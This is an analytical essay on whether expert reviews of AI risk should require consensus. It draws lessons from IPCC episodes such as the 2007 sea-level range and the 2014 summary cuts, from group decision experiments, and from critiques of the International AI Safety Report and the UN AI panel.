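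The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Members of a real panel can talk before they vote. If they want the same thing and share what they know, they can pool their judgements and vote together, and the voting rule hardly matters. If their interests conflict, the jury model errs in the other direction, because a member who wants a source kept out will vote no whatever the others think. The model also assumes independent evidence, which the five blocs make doubtful. It gives no reason to believe that members of either AI review vote this way, but it is a good reason not to read a unanimous decision as 40 separate endorsements, since some members may have agreed only because they assumed the others knew better.

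### Matching the procedure to the decision

A veto does the most harm at admission, since readers may never learn that a source was excluded. A review could instead give each doubtful source to three screeners with no stake in it and follow the majority. If each screener accepts 95% of sound sources and 20% of unsound ones, and they judge independently, the majority admits 99% of the sound sources and 10% of the unsound ones. Requiring all three to agree would admit under 1% of the unsound sources but only 86% of the sound ones. The majority rule is better for most sources because the writers can still discount the bad ones it admits.

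Bargaining is a poor way to decide how much weight evidence deserves. If one expert has high confidence in a finding and another has low confidence, a compromise of "medium confidence" may describe nobody's view. Members could rate the evidence separately before they discuss it, then publish the range and the main reason for the difference. The Oxford proposal's norm of including all credible positions would work well at this stage.

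Consensus works best for settling wording, at least among the experts themselves. A person who objects to a sentence can propose a better one, and arguing over it often exposes an ambiguity that a vote would have left in place. But the discussion needs a deadline. If the UN Panel can't agree on a sentence by then, it could adopt the version that two thirds of its members support and let the others sign a dissent note. The Safety Report can leave the decision to its Chair, as it does now, but it should let its writers and senior advisers write dissent notes too.

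Line-by-line approval by governments makes sense for a short summary that they will later rely on in negotiations, because a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute. It suits an annual AI report badly because, as a United Nations University brief on scientific panels (2025) concluded, technologies like AI need faster reporting cycles than traditional panels have developed. If governments want to endorse something, they could vote on a two-page statement after the experts have published the full report.

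A single veto does suit one decision, which is whether to print details that could help someone build a weapon. If a reviewer with the relevant expertise thinks a passage about a pathogen is dangerous, the others should leave it out even if they disagree, because they can add it to a later edition but can't withdraw it once people have read it.

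## What the record shows about consensus

Supporters of consensus expect it to improve an assessment, because many participants check each claim and then feel committed to the result. Critics expect it to distort the assessment, because the easiest way to satisfy an objector is to weaken or drop the claim. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by producing the same review with and without a consensus requirement and seeing which version later proved more accurate. The available evidence comes from case studies in climate science, a count of edits to the IPCC's summaries, and experiments on groups that weren't writing reviews.

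### Scientists who prefer to understate

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, reviewed how earlier climate predictions had turned out. They concluded that scientists lean towards the less alarming answer, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". In one of their examples, satellites measured a sea level rise of about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the best estimate in the IPCC's 2001 projections for those years was under 2 millimetres a year.

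Their explanation is mainly about professional habits. Scientists value restraint and scepticism, and a dramatic claim seems to violate both. A researcher who raises a false alarm may also lose more credibility than one who was too cautious.

Brysse and colleagues chose their cases, so their study can't show how often scientists understate. Thirteen years is also a short period for judging a sea-level trend. By contrast, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) found that temperature projections did not systematically overstate or understate warming. Their paper, *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual drivers of warming, such as emissions.

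A bigger difficulty in using this work against consensus is that the habit Brysse and colleagues describe belongs to individual scientists, so an author working alone would presumably understate too. To show that the procedure causes understatement, we would need to compare a group's report with what its members thought separately. The IPCC's process also let through an overstatement, the false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers.

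The bias may not run in the same direction in AI either. AI researchers can attract money and attention with bold claims about what a system can do, whereas climate scientists rarely gain from exaggerating.

### The ice sheets in the 2007 report

In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. The range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", meaning the chance that ice sheets would slide into the ocean faster. The 2001 assessment had given an upper figure of 88 centimetres by 2100. A reader comparing the two upper figures would have thought the outlook had improved, although scientists had recently observed glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speeding up.

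*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) draws on interviews with scientists and IPCC documents to trace how an earlier agreement about the West Antarctic Ice Sheet broke down. The IPCC's 2001 authors thought the ice sheet was very unlikely to add much to sea level during this century. New observations then undermined the models behind that view, and the next report's authors couldn't agree on a replacement, so they gave no projection for the ice sheet.

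New knowledge was only part of the reason. O'Reilly and colleagues also blame how the IPCC selected authors and how those authors worked together in their writing groups. Different authors reading the same papers might have produced a numerical estimate.

The summary disclosed the gap. It warned that larger values could not be ruled out, and that the upper figures would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if ice flow increased in line with temperature. That would raise the top of the range to as much as 79 centimetres, a third more than the number in the table. A footnote said the 2001 range would have been similar if the 2001 report had treated uncertainty in the same way. A coastal engineer who copied only the range from the table would have missed these qualifications.

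In 2013 the IPCC included rapid ice flow and projected 26 to 82 centimetres of sea level rise for the last two decades of the century. The top of the range was 23 centimetres, or 39%, higher than in 2007. Some of that increase reflects six years of new research, and the two ranges don't have quite the same statistical meaning, so the increase doesn't measure only what the earlier report left out.

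The scientists, not governments, caused this omission by giving numbers only where they could agree on them. Their range therefore stayed narrow just as they were becoming less sure about the ice. They discussed the ice studies in the assessment's chapters but gave them no weight in the figure that most people used.

In *The Limits of Consensus* (*Science*, 2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues criticised this practice and argued that the IPCC should pay as much attention to poorly understood extremes as to the outcomes on which experts agreed. An AI review could make the same mistake if it gave a numerical range for well-measured programming skills but only a sentence of prose on loss of control. It would do better to give two or three estimates of that contested risk, with the reasons for each.

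### What governments cut in 2014

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's volume on mitigation. The scientists' draft included figures comparing emissions across four income groups of countries. The figures showed emissions growing fast in the upper-middle-income group, which included China. Some governments objected, and the figures were removed from the summary.

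The objectors had an obvious political interest. The UN climate convention places heavier duties on a fixed list of developed countries, and a chart by income could have been used to argue for extending those duties to other countries.

They also had a reasonable technical point. Countries reach the upper-middle-income group when their economies grow quickly, so a chart that sorts countries by their latest income and shows their past emissions will almost inevitably show rapid emissions growth for that group. *Political implications of data presentation* (Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, 2014) argues that no way of grouping countries is politically neutral. Still, the scientists could have added a second chart with different groups, which would have given readers more information than no chart.

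The figures stayed in the longer technical summary and in the chapters, which still give median emissions per person in 2010 as about 13 tonnes in high-income countries and 1.4 tonnes in low-income ones. The governments therefore changed what a busy minister would see, but did not remove the data or the studies behind them.

Another part of the same summary shrank even more. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that negotiators had deleted almost 75% of the summary's section on that topic, sometimes because just one or two countries objected. The chapter itself remained intact. Stavins was defending his own work, so his account may be one-sided, but comparing the draft with the approved summary supports his complaint that the section lost most of its content.

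### Whether approval improves the text

Cases like Berlin become well known because something went wrong. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) studied the ordinary pattern in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, comparing drafts with approved texts across recent assessments. The summaries usually grew, by 17% to 53%, but politically sensitive passages shrank when governments couldn't agree on them.

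They also followed one summary through every stage. Most of the changes came before the approval meeting, when its authors responded to governments' written comments, and these mainly made the text clearer, more rigorous and better explained. Changes at the meeting had more to do with policy relevance, fuller lists of examples and fine points of expert judgement. The IPCC's summaries did about as well on standard readability measures as other professionally edited assessments. Some, but not all, became easier to read during the process.

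This is the best evidence that review by governments can help, but it doesn't separate the effect of their comments from the effect of their power over the final text. If governments could only send written comments, the authors would presumably still make most of the same improvements. An AI review could therefore get much of the benefit without a line-by-line approval meeting.

Length and readability also don't measure accuracy. Mach and colleagues counted and classified changes, but a longer sentence with more examples can still be less faithful to the chapter. In a better test, independent experts would compare both versions of each sentence, without knowing which was which, and judge which better matched the evidence. Three of the four authors had also helped to run the IPCC working group whose summary they followed, which gave them access to the drafts but may have made them more sympathetic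 to the process.

### Whether governments stand by what they approved

The political argument for consensus is that governments find it hard to disown a text they approved. Bommasani says the IPCC's approved summaries have a "perceived binding force" because governments are not supposed to reopen their content in the UN climate talks. Pouget and colleagues add that the process of reaching agreement is valuable in itself, since the officials involved also take part in other negotiations and shape policy at home.

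The IPCC's report on global warming of 1.5°C tested this argument. Governments requested the report in 2015 and approved its summary in South Korea on 6 October 2018. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The conference also worked by consensus, so these four countries could block the stronger word. Governments eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion" but not the report itself.

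All four governments belonged to the body that had approved the summary by consensus. The United States had declared when it accepted the report that it was not endorsing the findings. Approval therefore did little to make reluctant governments support the report in public. It may still have discouraged them from challenging the findings, since the dispute in Katowice was over a verb and the four didn't produce a rival estimate of the risks. We can't tell from one case whether they would have produced one without the approval process.

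The *International AI Safety Report* is an imperfect comparison to the IPCC. The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition and then withheld its support, having approved none of the text. In both cases a powerful government stepped back when it wanted to, but the IPCC has a text that the American delegation accepted, and other countries can quote it back to the United States.

The climate cases differ in who made the change and in what happened to the evidence:

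| Case | Who made the change | What changed | What happened to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level range, 2007 | The scientists | Rapid ice flow got no weight in the main figure | Remained in the chapters |
| Income-group figures, 2014 | Governments | The summary lost the figures | Remained in the chapters and technical summary |
| International cooperation, 2014 | Governments | The summary lost most of a section | Remained in the chapter |
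| 1.5°C report, 2018 | Four governments | The conference's response became weaker | The report stayed the same |

No objector in these cases kept a study out of an assessment. Objections affected the weight given to studies, the wording, or how governments received the finished report. This may be because the IPCC doesn't let governments vote on sources. It may also be because sources that authors quietly drop to avoid an argument leave no record. We therefore can't tell from the climate record how much harm it would do to require consensus for admitting sources.

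### Experiments on groups

One line of laboratory research comes closer to the problem of admitting sources, because it concerns facts that never enter the discussion. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. When every student read the full set of facts, which clearly favored one candidate, 83% of groups chose that candidate.

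In other groups, the researchers split up the facts so that each student saw only a few of the best candidate's good points and a rival looked better. The four students still had all the facts between them and could have identified the best candidate by sharing them, but only 24% of these groups did. When the students started with different favourites, the figure was 12%. The groups spent their time on what everyone already knew, and points that only one student had read often didn't come up or had little effect.

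The result has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups whose facts were divided among members were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which every member had all the facts.

An expert review has some protection against this. Its members have months instead of minutes, they exchange written drafts, and they know who specialises in what. Stewart and Stasser (1995) found that groups brought up more of the scattered facts when told which member was the expert on which candidate. The UN Panel's working groups serve a similar purpose, and its preliminary report does include specialist facts, such as the mistranslations into Tigrinya.

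But there is also far more evidence for the Panel's members to overlook. If only one of them reads Chinese evaluations of Chinese models, or knows of an unpublicised failure in a hospital, the other 39 may agree without hearing that evidence, even if nobody vetoes it. The best protection is to have members submit what they know in writing before the discussion starts.

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) found a benefit from consensus. They asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then formed groups of five and agreed on answers to some of the questions. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers.

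Discussion probably helped people to discard wild guesses and to reason from things they did know. Averaging over several groups then cancelled some of the mistakes that each group had made. The second step only works if the groups make different mistakes. If each of k groups has a typical error of σ, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of their average is:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

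Suppose a panel of 40 splits into eight groups of five, and each group's estimate of some quantity is typically off by 4 points. If the groups' errors are independent, the average of the estimates is typically off by 1.4 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the members read the same papers and trained in the same departments, the average is typically off by 3 points.

Neither AI review averages the answers of separate small groups, as the experiment did. The UN Panel's seven groups cover different subjects, so each question gets only one answer. The experiment supports consensus within several small groups that work separately, but gives little support to a single consensus among 40 people. It also used questions with known answers. A review could use the method for forecasts, such as next year's longest time horizon, but nobody can later look up a number for how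 serious the risk of losing control was.

A third experiment used real experts. In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) placed experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health in four mock panels, which all scored the same grant applications. After discussion, the members of each panel agreed more with one another, but the four panels agreed less with each other than before. One panel's consensus was therefore a poor guide to what another would decide. Scoring a grant is more a matter of taste than judging whether a benchmark is faulty, so the effect on a scientific review may be smaller. Even so, agreement within one panel may not reflect agreement among experts in general.

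### Dissent in the Safety Report

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition of the Safety Report, has a page headed "Differing views". Both dissent notes on the page are from one member of the 32-member advisory panel, the Irish nominee Ciarán Seoighe.

He objected to the negative tone because he was concerned that readers might think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice. In his second note he asked later editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the spread of information, and to include regulatory approaches as well as technical fixes. He also called the absence of human rights assessments, carried out before developers build or release a system, a "significant omission".

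Seoighe's first note is about wording and the second is mainly about scope, although a wider scope would bring in new kinds of evidence. Seoighe did not ask the writers to admit or remove a particular source.

The other 31 nominees did not necessarily agree with everything. In their conclusion, the contributors write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Most of those disagreements may have been among the writers, who had no right to a note. Some nominees may also have thought a public objection too awkward, or too much work for a report that the government was going to publish anyway.

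The writers present some of the disagreement in the text itself. They describe mathematical results which suggest that no general-purpose AI system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, then give the opposing case that developers can often meet several definitions together and that making a system fairer need not reduce its accuracy much. They also state that experts have no consensus on how likely the worst risks are. The passage on fairness is more useful than a dissent note because it gives the evidence on both sides, while Seoighe's notes record his opinion without citing any evidence.

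In his closing note to the interim edition, Bengio explains that the team intentionally took no input from private companies, to avoid conflicts of interest. The writers still cited companies' published research. He then invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition. The rule was publicly stated and applied to every company, and he could reverse it after one edition. An informal veto on company evidence would have been harder to notice and undo.

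### The UN Panel's smooth text

Tucker and colleagues accuse the UN Panel of presenting a consensus that smooths over disagreements in its July 2026 report. They argue that the Panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as agreement, and that forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree. They think the Panel is most valuable when it shows which questions are contested and why. They want it to explain the competing positions and the basis for each, and to publish summaries of its meetings.

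Their best example is the Panel's treatment of existing regulation. They object that it concentrates on the inadequacy of governance frameworks that are still largely untested and neglects instruments already in operation, such as the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and China's binding rules on algorithms. They also consider this emphasis dangerous, because governments that think the existing rules are useless may act at their own discretion. In June 2026, for example, an American export-control directive compelled Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, and officials reversed it after 18 days.

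This shows that informed people outside the Panel disagree with it, but not that any member did. Tucker and colleagues don't cite a draft or a member's account. The charge is also too broad, since the Panel explained how far economists differ on growth and why. But the members could easily answer the criticism by publishing their differences on regulation in the same way. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether the members agree or are staying quiet out of politeness.

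A disclaimer that individuals may not endorse every point is normal for a large group. Pouget and colleagues put a similar one on their own 24-author paper. Such disclaimers protect the authors but don't help readers find the points in dispute.

The Panel's definition of AI has attracted a more specific complaint. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares it with three earlier official definitions and argues that the people who build AI have gradually dropped out:

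| Definition | What it calls the system's objectives | Whether it mentions design |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | Yes |
| OECD, revised 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | Yes |
| UN Panel, 2026 | No objectives mentioned | No |

The Panel describes AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", learning from experience represented by data. Salvaggio objects that this language makes AI sound like a person and hides the companies that choose its data and purposes. He thinks other governments will copy the definition, including this omission. He also points out that the Panel writes on page 38 that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

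He is right that the definition fits badly with page 38. It is less clear that the definition will weaken anyone's responsibility, because a law can define a thing without mentioning its maker and still hold the maker responsible. The EU's definition doesn't mention companies either, but the AI Act imposes duties on them in other articles.

Salvaggio attributes the Panel's wording partly to Bengio's concern with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. That is doubtful as the main explanation, because the table shows that the OECD had dropped "human-defined" before the Panel existed. Perhaps forty people from different fields found it easier to agree on what AI systems do than on who answers for them. Seeking consensus on wording typically has this effect, but without the drafts this explanation is a guess. The definition does not prevent the Panel from admitting a study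 of how companies make decisions. At most, it could make members less likely to look for one.

### Whether to copy the IPCC

Participants in a workshop of 22 experts liked the idea of an international body that would synthesise separate models of AI risk, as the IPCC does for climate, but they warned against copying the IPCC too closely. According to Jackson and colleagues, the participants thought the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and that its reports had understated how fast the climate was changing. They expected an AI body to face similar pressure, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to make their systems look safe.

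The climate cases support this warning only in part. The scientists themselves left a serious risk out of the 2007 sea-level range. Governments cut the 2014 summary, but the figures they removed compared countries' emissions and did not estimate how dangerous climate change would be. The workshop's claim combines the two cases. Jackson and colleagues call the IPCC's limitations well documented but cite no study of them in that passage. They also compare the IPCC's reports with the upper range of model projections, a harsh standard because actual warming should usually fall below the upper end.

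The prediction about AI is still plausible. The one published complaint about the Safety Report's tone was that it was too negative, and governments with large AI industries have more at stake than Ireland does. Pouget and colleagues say pressure would do the most damage when a report assigns likelihoods to future scenarios. Nobody can prove a delegate wrong about the chance of a catastrophe in 2035, because there is no measurement to check the claim against, as there is for a benchmark score.

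No review body can avoid the pressure entirely. The workshop's participants recognised that having many members gives a body legitimacy but also gives governments and companies more openings to bargain. A small body of specialists can work faster but may struggle to win trust or get the information it needs.

They were more confident about keeping several models of the same risk instead of forcing everyone to accept one. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, readers can have more confidence in the result. If the answers differ, the modellers can look for the assumption responsible. Two models may also disagree about the size of a risk and still rank three safety measures in the same order, which may be all a government needs to know before choosing one. The 2007 report could have used this approach by giving a sea-level range for each view of the ice sheets.

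Bommasani argues the opposite, that NeurIPS should lead the search for consensus and that parallel efforts could do harm by pulling researchers towards separate conclusions. Governments already write rules that depend on technical judgements, he says, and scientists who can't agree leave those judgements to others. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies to test their most capable models with "state of the art" methods, but researchers have not agreed on what those are. Under President Biden, the US used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to decide which developers had to report their safety tests, and researchers still dispute whether computing power is a good guide to risk.

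Testing methods are good subjects for consensus, because an agreed method lets people compare results even if another would have been nearly as good. Consensus suits forecasts less well, because agreement on the wrong number is worse than an open dispute. Bommasani largely accepts this. He concedes that seeking consensus favours quantified, expected outcomes and can play down extreme possibilities, and he notes that AI experts disagree most about those extremes.

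He answers the objection that AI researchers are too divided by saying that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first. People who disagree about the danger can still agree on what to measure. He gives the example of openly released models, where experts dispute how much risk the release adds but broadly agree that the added risk is what to assess.

Bommasani proposes to start with cheap trials, including debates at NeurIPS and surveys of researchers before and after the conference. The first survey would record what people thought before they heard one another, which neither the IPCC nor the AI reviews publish. If opinions then moved closer together, organisers could ask what had changed people's minds. The survey would still reflect who attends NeurIPS, and Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on the AI industry for funding.
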